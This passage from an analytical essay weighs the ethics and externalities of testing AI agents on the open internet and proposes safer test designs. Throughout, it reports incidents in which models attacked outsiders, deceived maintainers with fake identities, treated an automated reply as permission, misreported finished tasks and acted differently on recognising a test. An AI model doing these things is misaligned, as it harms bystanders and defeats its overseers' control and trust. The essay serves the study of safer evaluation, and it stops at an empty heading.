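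XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both saw far less of this behaviour in newer models but disagree about why. Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. In Anthropic's September simulations, recognising a test seemed to have the opposite effect, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had said the environment was fake. Either way, a model that obeys an instruction in a simulation might not obey it on the real internet.

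Newer models do not always behave better. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### What an instruction can be relied on to do

Clear instructions would probably have prevented some of the attacks. In replays, a note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7, and permission to give up stopped the research model. The early Opus 4.6 might not have needed an instruction if its abort command had worked. These agents had misjudged what they were allowed to do or had no way out of an impossible task. Fixing either problem takes very little effort. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that AISI is adding checks to confirm that agents can solve its exercises by the intended route, which removes one reason for agents to stray.

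Instructions also have to be true. The people running the tests believed there was no internet access, which is why Anthropic's prompts said so, and clearer wording about it would not have helped. They could still have listed the systems in scope without knowing whether there was internet access.

Instructions offer much less protection against an agent like Mythos 5. Even if an operator's warning worked as well as the edited notes, 13% of the runs that reached the decision would still turn into attacks. Over ten such runs, assuming they are independent, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.87^10, or about 75%. Once an attack has begun, the most promising instruction is a prohibition given immediately before the next harmful step, but anyone who knows when that step is coming could stop the run instead.

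An evaluator could have the rule repeated automatically before every action. The 90% figure suggests that this would help, though one replay in ten continued despite the reminder. Constant reminders would also spoil a test of whether an agent respects unstated limits. Evaluators test a new model because they don't yet know how it will behave, including whether it will obey a rule when it is stuck, so they can't rely on its obedience to keep outsiders safe.

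## Who bears the cost, and can it be justified?

An evaluator who cannot rely on an agent to obey puts outsiders at risk whenever the agent can reach them. The evaluator gets the test results, but outsiders bear part of the risk. Economists call such a risk an externality because it falls on people who did not choose the activity that causes it. Factory smoke is the textbook example. Society may still want the factory, but its owner has little reason to take the smoke into account.

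### What outsiders pay

UK AISI found no "real-world harm" from its July test. If harm means only stolen data or damaged systems, it excludes most of the burden that such tests place on outsiders.

| Cost | Who paid it | Counted as harm in this narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Maintainers and GitHub users who examined suspicious code; people who received unwanted email | No |
| Clean-up | GitHub and PyPI; companies that had to replace credentials | No |
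| Exposed credentials and data | Hugging Face; companies in Anthropic's tests | Yes |
| Damaged reputation | Heifer International; Scott Shambaugh | No |
| Less trust in strangers' contributions | Maintainers; honest newcomers | No |

A company must replace any credentials an agent has copied and search its records for further damage, even if nobody misuses the credentials. The copied material may also remain in the evaluator's transcripts. Anthropic said in July that it could publish only one transcript, lightly redacted, because it had to protect the affected organisations.

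Loss of trust is the hardest harm to measure. Free software depends on maintainers accepting work from people they have never met. If a newcomer and the reviewer who vouches for them may be the same agent, maintainers have to check more carefully, and honest newcomers wait longer. UK AISI ended its incident report by advising organisations to be cautious about outside code and contributions. The advice is sensible, but following it takes time that AISI does not pay for.

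The count is also low because the maintainer and the GitHub user took their own precautions. A count of harm leaves out the cases where those precautions worked.

### When is a test worth running?

A simple model shows how an evaluator's decision can differ from what would be best for everyone. Let b be the evaluator's own benefit from a test and c its own cost. An evaluator that considers only itself will run the test when b > c.

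Let B be the total benefit of a run to everyone, including the evaluator, c the cost of the run, p the chance that it leads to an incident, and h the average harm to outsiders per incident. Society gains only if B > c + p × h. The evaluator can ignore the expected harm to outsiders, p × h, unless the law, bad publicity or its own conscience makes it take that harm into account.

Suppose a run costs the evaluator $500 and is worth $2,000 to the evaluator and $5,000 to society as a whole, and the average incident costs outsiders $50,000. These amounts are invented, but the two values of p below come from the tests at Anthropic and AISI.

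| | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident, p | 3 in 141,006, or about 1 in 47,000 | 9 in 43, or about 1 in 5 |
| Expected harm per run, p × h | $1.06 | $10,465 |
| Society's gain or loss per run | Gain of about $4,499 | Loss of about $5,965 |
| Largest h at which a run is worthwhile | About $211 million | $21,500 |

The evaluator gains $1,500 per run from either test, so it would run both, although on these figures society would want only the first.

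Even a low rate can produce many incidents over enough runs. If Anthropic's rate stayed the same over a million runs, about 21 incidents would cost outsiders a total of just over $1 million. The expected cost for its 141,006 runs is $150,000, so a one-off check of the internet connection would have been worthwhile at any price below that.

The comparison is unfair to AISI, because Anthropic's three incidents were successful break-ins, while most of the attempts in AISI's test failed. If only one in ten of AISI's cases led to a $50,000 loss, the expected harm would be about $1,047 per run, and the test would be worth running. Whether the test is justified therefore depends heavily on h, which nobody has measured.

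Evaluators can also easily underestimate h from experience. Suppose that 99% of incidents cost $5,000 and 1% cost $50 million, perhaps because malicious code gets into software that thousands of companies use. The average is about $505,000, roughly a hundred times the cost of a typical incident. An evaluator could see dozens of incidents without seeing a $50 million one, even though those make up most of the expected harm.

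In practice, evaluators mostly decide how carefully to test, and the same problem arises. Suppose live monitoring adds $500 to the cost of a run and cuts p from 20% to 2%. If h is $50,000, the expected harm falls by 0.18 × $50,000 = $9,000, far more than the monitoring costs. But an evaluator that bears only 5% of the harm saves just $450 by monitoring, so it is $50 better off without it.

Competition adds to this pressure. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey, 2013) notes that researchers face time pressure to publish, win tenure and deliver on grants, which can conflict with ethical considerations. AI developers also have release dates to meet.

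Testing also has an external benefit, because others can use what an evaluator learns about safety. Anthropic began its search after reading about OpenAI's incident, and it did not have to pay OpenAI for the warning. An evaluator that cannot charge others for what they learn may therefore test too little. If a well-contained run cost $3,000, the evaluator in the example would not pay for it, because its own benefit is only $2,000, even though society would gain $2,000 overall. This is one reason for governments to fund testing, as Britain does through AISI. The external benefit depends on the evaluator publishing what it finds.

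An industry can run too few tests and still take too little care in each one. Public funding for tests would address the shortage, and making evaluators pay for the harm they cause would address the lack of care.

However, the model only adds up gains and losses. A test that costs a small company $50,000 can pass if it gives a million strangers a benefit worth ten cents each. The company might reasonably object, and pointing to the positive total would not answer its objection.

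### Do outsiders count as research subjects?

Ethical theories have concentrated on harming people and paid little attention to exposing them to a risk of harm, according to *Does benefit justify research with children?* Medical researchers, however, have had to deal with such risks in practice, because a volunteer who agrees to be infected in a trial can infect someone who did not consent.

Rules for research on people mainly protect the subjects of the research. The main American rules, the Common Rule, define a subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information, either by dealing with that person or from identifiable private data. *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), in which the US Office for Human Research Protections summarises a workshop it held, describes many people outside this definition whom research can affect.

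In one of its examples, a professor who wanted to see how managers respond to complaints wrote to 200 leading restaurants, falsely claiming that a diner had contracted severe food poisoning. Reviewers would not ordinarily classify this as human-subjects research, although a chef or waiter could have lost their job because of it.

Outsiders in agent tests are often in a similar position. AISI was studying Mythos 5, not the maintainer the agent tried to deceive. The company that lost data in Anthropic's test was not a living individual. By contrast, the people who answered questions for the AI Village's experiment were clearly subjects. So the definition gives more protection to people who fill in a questionnaire than to people whose systems an agent attacks.

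Bioethicists call people who fall into this gap "bystanders". At the workshop, Jonathan Kimmelman of McGill University defined bystander risk as the prospect that research activities will directly harm identifiable people other than the subjects. He excluded harm caused by the knowledge the research produces. An agent's break-in during a test is therefore a bystander harm, but a later crime by somebody who learned the technique from the published results is not.

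David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wanted to limit the duty to identifiable third parties, because protecting unknown members of the public starts to resemble making public policy. Seema Shah, a bioethicist, and Donn Colby, an HIV researcher, disagreed. A participant in an HIV trial may infect a casual partner whom the researchers will never hear of, and the infection harms that partner as much as it would harm someone they could identify.

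Their view fits agent tests better. AISI could have foreseen that an agent with internet access and a hacking task might find somebody like the maintainer, even though it could not have named him in advance. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* sets a more modest standard, that researchers should address third-party risks they can identify and prevent. That standard would also have covered this case, because AISI could identify the risk and already had network controls that could have prevented most of it.

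Resnik and Sharp (2006), in *Protecting Third Parties in Human Subjects Research*, argued that the general duty to avoid doing harm requires review boards, the committees that approve research on people, to consider directly affected third parties. Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, replied that these boards are the wrong bodies to do this because they review only research on human subjects, while studies of plants or nanotechnology can also endanger people. Hausman added that board members might apply the same standards to people who consented and people who did not.

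A hacking test supports Hausman's first point, since a board that considers only human subjects might never review it. But he agrees with Resnik and Sharp that third parties need protection. He thinks they need stricter protection than subjects do, because they haven't accepted the risk or received anything in return.

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapted the principles of medical research ethics for computer scientists. It covers potential harm to people whether or not they are research subjects, and calls for respect towards individuals "who are not targets of research yet are impacted". By this standard, researchers who test an agent should consider everyone it attacks or deceives.

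### Could evaluators do without consent?

An evaluator cannot ask every potential victim of an internet-connected agent for permission. Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem, and American rules let a review board waive consent if a study meets four conditions, which *The Menlo Report* sets out. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not adversely affect people's rights and welfare, the research must be impracticable without the waiver, and the researchers must inform people afterwards where appropriate. These rules were written for research subjects, but they are a useful test of how an evaluator treated outsiders.

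Minimal risk means a risk comparable to the risks of daily life. This definition seems to help evaluators, because daily life online includes spam, malicious software and attempted break-ins. *The Menlo Report* gives the example of a researcher who runs live malicious software to study it and might accidentally infect other computers. Reviewers should compare this risk with the risks users already face, and weigh it against the value of the research.

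UK AISI could hardly make that argument about its July test. It described an agent's attempts to manipulate real people as "something we've never previously observed", and gave this novelty as a reason to pay attention. The more novel a behaviour is, the less it resembles a risk that people already face and know how to handle. At the workshop, Shah similarly called for special caution about uncommon risks, because people who do not expect them cannot take precautions. The researcher in the malware example also had several layers of protection, which the AISI and Anthropic tests lacked.

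The second condition is a problem whenever an agent breaks into a system, because a company has a right to keep others out of its database even if the intruder takes nothing.

The third condition is easier to meet when the evaluator wants to study strangers' reactions, as in the AI Village's fundraisers. But evaluators can study how agents behave towards people without using unsuspecting victims. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, lasting memory and extensive control over their own machines, and recruited twenty researchers to interact with them for two weeks. The researchers impersonated the agents' owners and tried to manipulate the agents. Some agents disclosed sensitive information, and one disabled its own email program to keep a secret. The researchers had agreed to spend time on this and knew they were dealing with AI agents.

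Evaluators did more to meet the fourth condition than the others. AISI worked with GitHub to notify users, and Anthropic contacted the companies within days of finding the break-ins. *The Menlo Report* advises researchers to plan for this in advance, for instance by listing whom to notify. If they cannot reach everyone, they may be able to notify a service provider that can limit the damage, as GitHub did.

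In medicine, an independent board decides whether a study meets these conditions, whereas AISI itself weighed the risk of internet access. Even an honest evaluator can be a poor judge of its own tests, because it sees most of the benefits and few of the harms.

### How much risk is acceptable?

*Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* states that American rules set no specific limit on the risk researchers may impose on people outside a study. *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018) names risks to bystanders as one of two recurring questions that the rules handle poorly. The other is how to judge research that carries substantial risks and offers its participants no direct benefit.

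Both questions came up in 2017, when a working group advised NIH on a proposal to infect volunteers with the Zika virus, which can cause severe birth defects. The group thought that consent and precautions such as confinement could justify the risks to the volunteers. But nobody knew how long the volunteers would remain infectious, and their future sexual partners and unborn children could not consent or protect themselves. The group recommended that the risk to third parties be close to zero, found that the trial could not meet this standard, and advised against running it at that time.

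The group also doubted the trial's social value, partly because the vaccine's sponsors did not plan to wait for the results. Similarly, an agent test that decides whether a developer releases a dangerous model has more social value than one whose results will change nothing. AISI ran its July test to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The comparison is useful, but imposing a risk on strangers is harder to justify for that purpose than for a release decision.

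Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania compared three possible limits at the workshop. The first, the Zika group's near-zero standard, protects bystanders more than research subjects, since a review board may let researchers expose subjects to minimal risk without consent. She saw no reason for this difference, so her second limit was minimal risk. The third was negligence law's standard, which lets people impose reasonable risks on others without asking. Whether a risk is reasonable depends on what it achieves, whether a safer approach was available and whether those at risk could protect themselves.

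It is hard to say whether an agent test meets the first two standards. The chance that an agent will attack any particular person or company is tiny, because millions of others are online. But if every run had the incident rate observed at Anthropic, the chance of at least one incident in 141,006 runs would be about 95%. An evaluator could truthfully tell each outsider that their own risk was negligible, while being nearly certain that somebody would be harmed. Nir Eyal, who moderated the session, raised the same difficulty, noting that the chance of something bad happening to someone grows with the number of third parties.

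An evaluator should therefore consider the expected number of victims as well as the risk to each person. The risk is also uneven. It was far above average for a company that shared its name with a fictional target, and for a GitHub project that resembled the exercise.

*Bystanders, risks, and consent* (2019) is more permissive, arguing that the acceptable risk to bystanders should rise with a trial's expected gains, and that researchers may sometimes impose even significant risks of serious harm without consent. Participants' consent usually matters because a trial may harm them while using them for its purposes, which is very hard to justify. A bystander who catches an infection has not been used in that way.

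On this view, the outsiders in Anthropic's tests have a weaker complaint than people whose reactions an experimenter sets out to obtain. The company affected because of its name contributed nothing that Anthropic needed. But the outsiders still have a complaint, and those who hold the permissive view still have to ask whether the researcher could have obtained the same gains at less risk.

Both hacking tests fall short on that question, even under the lenient standard of reasonableness. AISI could have restricted its agents to approved sites, and Anthropic could have checked that its environment was closed. The people at risk did not know about the tests, so they had little chance to protect themselves. Resnik adds that a fair judgment of risk must rest on the best available evidence, but AISI relied on a judgment it had made about weaker models. The tests may have been valuable enough to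 justify some risk, but most of this risk was unnecessary.

An overly strict limit can also do harm. Jonathan Herington, a philosopher at the University of Rochester, pointed out that cancelling a study because of its risks can shift them to the people its findings would have protected. If AISI stopped testing hacking skills, people might later be harmed by a model that nobody had recognised as dangerous. A near-zero limit is easier to defend for agent tests than for Zika studies, because it need not mean cancelling the test. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes strict isolation of volunteers as a way to bring the risk to third parties close to zero and avoid the need for third parties' consent. Such isolation is a considerable burden on the volunteers, whereas isolating an agent mostly burdens the evaluator.

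### Two earlier experiments on online communities

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent a handful of proposed changes to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They used false identities and deliberately introduced flaws to see whether the maintainers would notice. They said they warned the maintainers before anyone could add the flawed code to the kernel. They consulted their university's review board only after the experiment, and the board decided that it was not human-subjects research. A leading security conference accepted their paper on these "hypocrite commits" for its 2021 meeting.

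The Linux community took a different view. In April 2021, after another member of the same research group submitted more dubious changes, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the university. The university's computer science department suspended the research, and Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew the paper. Kernel developers then rechecked 435 earlier contributions from there and found that most were sound but 39 needed repair.

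The experiment itself took little of the maintainers' time, but most of the harm came from the loss of trust. People who had no part in the experiment had to recheck years of work, and honest contributors at Minnesota lost their standing along with the researchers. An estimate that counted only the time spent on the fake changes would have missed nearly all of this harm.

The attack by Mythos 5 on a GitHub project was similar, although AISI did not plan it. In both cases, maintainers who did not know about the test were offered flawed or malicious code under a false identity. Wu and Lu knew which changes were flawed and could warn the maintainers in time, but AISI did not know what its agent was doing and could not warn anyone, so the project had to rely on its own maintainer.

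The second experiment used AI from the start. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, to test how persuasive the comments were. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-generated comments, but the researchers did not tell users or moderators. Some comments were written as if by a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The researchers also had an AI model guess users' age, gender and politics from their earlier posts so it could tailor its arguments to them.

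A university ethics committee had warned the researchers beforehand that the project was exceptionally challenging. It advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. When the researchers told the moderators about the experiment in 2025, the moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead investigator a formal warning. But the committee considered the risks minimal and thought the findings too important to suppress. The moderators rejected this reasoning, and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future studies.

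In both cases, the formal reviewers were more lenient than the communities. The Minnesota board asked whether the study involved human subjects, while the maintainers objected to the deception and wasted work. The Zurich committee considered the risk of trauma, while the forum's members also objected that the researchers had used a place for honest argument without their permission. Reviewers can easily miss this sort of harm if nobody from the community takes part.

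The researchers could have asked someone to consent on the community's behalf. *The Menlo Report* suggests that a network's owner may be able to consent for its users when asking each of them is impracticable. A few senior Linux maintainers could have approved a test without warning their colleagues, much as managers approve fake phishing emails to staff. It is less clear that Reddit could have agreed on behalf of people discussing their personal beliefs, and GitHub certainly cannot agree to a stranger attacking a project it hosts. But the researchers would have learned something about the burden of their experiment even if they had been refused.

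### Can evaluators defend the harm?

One defence is that real attackers will do the same things anyway. Medical researchers face a similar argument when they work in places where a disease is already common. *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* reports that interviewees disagreed widely about it. A scientist in Africa thought a small additional risk to third parties mattered little in practice there, whereas a researcher from a high-income country emphasised unlikely but severe outcomes.

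Outsiders are not safe even without the test, but the test adds one more attack to those they already face. Criminals will not leave a maintainer alone just because an evaluator's agent has already bothered them. The existence of real attackers is a reason to measure what agents can do, but it does not justify using an unsuspecting company for the measurement.

The argument works better for a company whose weaknesses an attacker would soon have found, because it may be better off if an evaluator breaks in first and tells it. Companies pay security testers to do this, but they agree to it in advance and hear about the weaknesses promptly, whereas Anthropic's victims waited up to several months. An uninvited agent may also take credentials and data, as Opus 4.7 did.

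A second defence is that outsiders benefit from the warning, which is true of outsiders in general. Maintainers learned from AISI's disclosure, before such attacks became common, that several friendly accounts may belong to one agent. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

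But those who benefit are mostly not those who were harmed. Medicine also asks some people to bear risks for the good of others, and the usual justification is that they agreed to it. Without consent, it would be fairer for those who gain from the knowledge to compensate those harmed in producing it, although money is a poor remedy for lost trust. In the example above, a run at Anthropic's rate brings society a gain of about $4,500 and an expected harm of $1.06, so a fund that compensated every victim in full would hardly affect whether the test was worth running. If the value of an evaluator's tests is too small to cover compensation for its victims, the tests were probably not worth running.

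The defence also holds only if the warning required the harm. Hobbhahn himself said that monitoring built for the test should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in the recent incidents, and said, "You just don't test without monitoring." With monitoring, AISI could have seen the agent prepare its attack and stopped the agent before it involved the maintainer, and the warning to the public would have been almost as useful.

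The last defence is that the harm so far has been small. This is correct if it means that nobody has reported a disaster, and it is a good reason not to treat every past test as a scandal. It is weaker evidence about future tests. Ten separate incidents without a disaster are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance of disaster as high as 26% per incident. More capable agents may also succeed where earlier ones failed, so past tests may understate the danger.

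The size of the harm also looks different to the person who bears it. Rob Pike's anger had little to do with lost time, and the members of the Reddit forum felt used even though the Zurich committee thought the risks were minimal. An evaluator can estimate how much time and money outsiders might lose to a test, but it is badly placed to decide for them that they should not mind.

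## How can a test stay realistic without exposing outsiders?

An evaluator who does not want to make that decision for other people can try to keep them out of the test, but it is difficult to do so without losing what made the open test informative. Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues described this problem in *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (2023), well before the incidents at AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI. They argued that sandboxes miss much of the real world's complexity, so people would have to test agents on the open internet, and that these tests had to be safe. They compared the situation with that of the biologists who set containment rules for recombinant DNA in 1975, when nobody knew how dangerous the new molecules might be.

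Evaluators can cut or restrict the agent's internet access, simulate the people and services it deals with, recruit participants, attack systems whose owners have agreed, or watch each run and stop it when it goes wrong. They can also combine these measures.

### Tools without an open connection

OpenAI reports that AISI opened the internet in July partly so that agents could download tools. An evaluator can instead install the tools beforehand and disconnect the sandbox, which protects outsiders from the agent as long as the connection is actually closed. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* concludes from the July incidents that the test environment is "part of the threat model, not neutral test apparatus". Evaluators should therefore check the sandbox for faults as carefully as they check the agent for dangerous skills.

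An agent in a closed sandbox has to do without anything the evaluator forgot to supply. When UK AISI released its sandboxing toolkit in 2025, it acknowledged that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need.

Results from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, suggest that the strongest models can succeed without an internet connection. The range simulates the network of a fictional research company with strong security controls and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave agents only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that every run took place with the internet off.

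GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The agents built or repaired tools during the runs, which made up for some of what they could not download. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

These results do not show how much the agents lost by being offline. A model that succeeds every time can only become faster or cheaper with a connection. GPT-5.6 Sol might have gained more, because it could have failed either because it lacked the skill or because it needed something from the internet. To find out which, an evaluator could first read the transcripts of the failed runs, see what the agent tried to download, and supply it for the next round. The evaluator could also raise the token limit, since UK AISI and Irregular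 found that recent models succeed at more hacking tasks when they are allowed more tokens.

Zero Energy was also unrealistic in ways unrelated to the internet. Its computers had automated protection but nobody responded to alerts, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. Both made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company. But the network also had none of the neglected old systems that accumulate in real organisations and often help attackers. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

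Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more reassuring about one of the same models. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. Two controlled tests can give different results on what looks like the same question because each evaluator decides what a "hardened" target contains.

Allowing a few named sites is a compromise between a closed sandbox and an open one. Naihin and colleagues mention an early example in which an agent could reach only a limited version of Wikipedia. Restricting access this way protects outsiders well if the agent can read the sites but not post on them. A list that gave agents full use of GitHub would not have prevented AISI's main incident, because that attack took place on GitHub.

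A local copy of useful software is safer, since agents can download from it without contacting the original site. But agents can still attack it, as OpenAI's agents did when they took control of the internal service that supplied their software packages.

An agent can also infer from a closed sandbox that it is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that, despite initial countermeasures, an agent in its sandbox had identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent that knows it is inside a testing institute has good reason to suspect a test, which makes its good behaviour less reassuring.

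### Simulated people and services

An evaluator can also simulate the websites and people an agent would normally deal with. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of how safely agents behave inside a company, includes a survey of such environments. In the most artificial ones, nothing the agent touches is real. For example, ConVerse, which contains 864 attacks, uses one language model to simulate the user's environment and another to play an outside agent. Other tests run working software in containers or virtual machines.

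A test called LivePI gives its agent live email, chat, web pages and a wallet, all controlled by the testers. These services behave as they normally would, but strangers do not receive the agent's messages.

Invented details can point to real people by accident, as Irregular's fictional company did. To reduce this risk, *DEPUTYBENCH* uses account numbers that fail the arithmetic check real ones pass, and web domains that nobody had registered at the time of writing. Some of its invented organisations may still share a name with a real one, and somebody could register the domains later. These precautions are useful as a second layer of protection, but the evaluator still needs to close the connection.

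AISI used a fully simulated environment to test whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders, as Mythos 5 had done in July. According to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, an automated pipeline wrote a varied set of detailed scenarios. AISI then ran them in a modified version of Petri, a tool in which one language model simulates another's environment.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Much of the behaviour resembled the July attack. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI also tried stricter instructions that limited the exercise to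 a list of local systems, but the model still occasionally completed an attack.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The 29.2% may therefore depend partly on the wording of that reply. A clear "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, and AISI could test this by rerunning the scenarios with a different reply.

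Evaluators can measure such a rate in simulation without attacking anyone. Estimating a rate of 29.2% to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 1.96² × 0.292 × 0.708 / 0.05² ≈ 318 independent runs. On the open internet, the same rate would mean about 93 completed attacks on strangers.

However, AISI based its scenarios on the recent incidents, so it already knew what to look for. The result shows that evaluators can check a new model for a known failure without involving outsiders, but not that a simulation would have revealed the failure before the incidents did. AISI said that spotting failures that earlier models have not shown remains an "urgent and open technical question". An automated pipeline can help by producing variations that nobody would have written by hand, but someone still has to specify the kind of situation.

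Comparing OpenAI's tests with AISI's shows how much the choice of scenario matters. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published a few weeks earlier, reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. In AISI's scenarios, however, it was more than four times as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to complete an attack. Both results may be correct, because a model can behave better in ordinary programming work and worse when a hacking exercise gives it a reason to attack. Someone who saw only OpenAI's result might have concluded that GPT-6 Astra was the safer of the two to connect to the internet.

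AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its test. If GPT-6 Astra detected the simulation, it might have behaved well for that reason, or it might have attacked because a simulated attack would hurt nobody. The rate on the real internet could therefore be higher or lower than 29.2%.

The July test allows a rough comparison with live behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol took out-of-scope actions in 1 of 35 live runs, or 3%. The 95% interval is about 0.1% to 15%, which is consistent with the simulated 6.3% but also with many other rates. Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its live runs and tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs in the 100 scenarios by Järviniemi and colleagues. Those scenarios were written to test for attacks on outsiders, while the live agents had to find their own targets, so awareness need not explain the gap. Mythos 5 was the more dangerous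 model in both settings, so an evaluator should probably trust a simulation more for comparing models than for estimating exact rates.

### Participants who have agreed

A simulated person can only respond in ways that a language model or scriptwriter comes up with. Evaluators who want real human responses can recruit people who know what they are joining, as Shapira and colleagues did for *Agents of Chaos* in February 2026. Twenty AI researchers from among the organisers' lab colleagues and collaborators volunteered to interact with a group of agents over two weeks and were encouraged to "break" them.

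Four of the six named agents ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All six used OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to chat services, tools and lasting memory. Each agent had an email account, access to a private Discord server, and its own isolated virtual machine that ran around the clock. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. The researchers deliberately departed from OpenClaw's security guidance, which includes advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels.

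Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled it, and most of the other participants had no authority over it. The organisers first gave the agents the names of people in the laboratory and told them to send each one a greeting. The participants could then try whatever they liked. They pretended to be other people, tried to use up the agents' resources, and planted instructions in material the agents would read.

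The organisers counted at least ten significant security breaches and wrote up eleven case studies. In several, agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information or believed someone posing as their owner. In others, they got stuck in wasteful loops or made a system unusable. In some cases, several agents passed on unsafe practices or spread damaging claims about someone. In a few cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not.

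Shapira and colleagues also describe five failed attempts. In one, an agent refused to help forge the sender of an email, and in another, an agent rejected an attempt to manipulate it.

The case in which an agent called Ash disabled its own email program shows what a persistent human can add to a test. A participant who did not own Ash asked it to keep a made-up password secret. Ash then revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, and the participant asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for this and suggested partial solutions, but the participant kept pushing. Ash eventually proposed resetting the whole email account, asked for confirmation, and went ahead. It lost access to its email and did not properly check that the secret was gone, and its owner had to bear the damage. A scripted participant might have given up after the first partial solution.

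The study was not meant to measure how often such failures happen. Shapira and colleagues point out that a single example can prove that a vulnerability exists, whereas showing that a system is robust takes much more evidence. The participants were also experts looking for weaknesses, so their experience does not reliably predict what would happen to ordinary users.

The agents were less independent than those in the hacking tests. People initiated most of their actions, and scheduled tasks often failed until a software upgrade on 10 February. Even when told to act autonomously, the agents usually asked for detailed instructions. One agent told to check email and reply when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered, and fixing this took several days. The study therefore provides little evidence about what an agent does after many hours of working alone, which is when the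 incidents at Irregular usually began.

The participants' consent did not cover everyone the agents could reach. During the greeting exercise, agents sometimes failed to find the right address, and the researchers had to correct them. An agent that guesses an address can write to a stranger, as the AI Village's agents tried to do hundreds of times. Limiting the agents to a list of permitted recipients would remove most of this risk and take very little away from the experiment.

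Recruits could also make hacking tests more realistic. Zero Energy had no human defenders, but AISI could ask a security team to defend the network while an agent attacks it. The network and the defenders' work would both be part of the exercise, so no outsider would need to be involved.

### Real systems with the owner's permission

A simulation can't easily recreate a working organisation's real users, old software and staff who are busy with other things. An evaluator can test an agent under these conditions if the organisation agrees.

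The British government has begun to use AI on its own systems in this way. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran a series of internal hackathons in which frontier AI helped find more than 400 software flaws in public-sector IT, all of which have since been patched. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mentions two pilots that helped identify and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. In July 2026 UK AISI described a similar, smaller exercise in which it used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform.

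In these exercises, the owner takes the risk but also receives the list of flaws and can repair them. The government's totals are less useful for judging an agent's skill, because they do not give a success rate and a "potential" vulnerability may turn out to be harmless. Finding a flaw also differs from using it to move through a network while defenders respond. A penetration test, in which hired attackers try to break into a network, comes closer to testing that ability. To measure an agent's skill in such a test, an evaluator would need to record every attempt, have the owner's staff confirm each reported flaw, and preferably give human testers the same network and time.

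Permission can also make a test less realistic. An owner will usually forbid the agent to destroy data or interrupt important services, limits that a criminal would not respect. Defenders may also be more alert than usual if they know a test is under way. To avoid this, the owner can keep the date from most of its staff, as long as somebody on duty knows how to stop the test.

Testing an agent on a system can put outsiders at risk even when the system's owner has agreed. A government network holds citizens' data and connects to suppliers, and neither group gave permission. The owner and evaluator should agree in writing which systems the agent may touch and block access to everything else, because the agent might ignore a written limit. They also need backups, protection for personal data, and someone on each side who can end the run. Starting with a part of the network that holds no personal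 data is safer still.

### Watching a run and stopping it

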